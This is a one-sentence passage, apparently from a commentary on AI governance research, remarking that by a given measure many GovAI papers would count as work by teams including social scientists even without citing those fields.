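By this measure, many GovAI papers would count as work by teams that included social scientists, even if they cited nothing from the fields critics had in mind.
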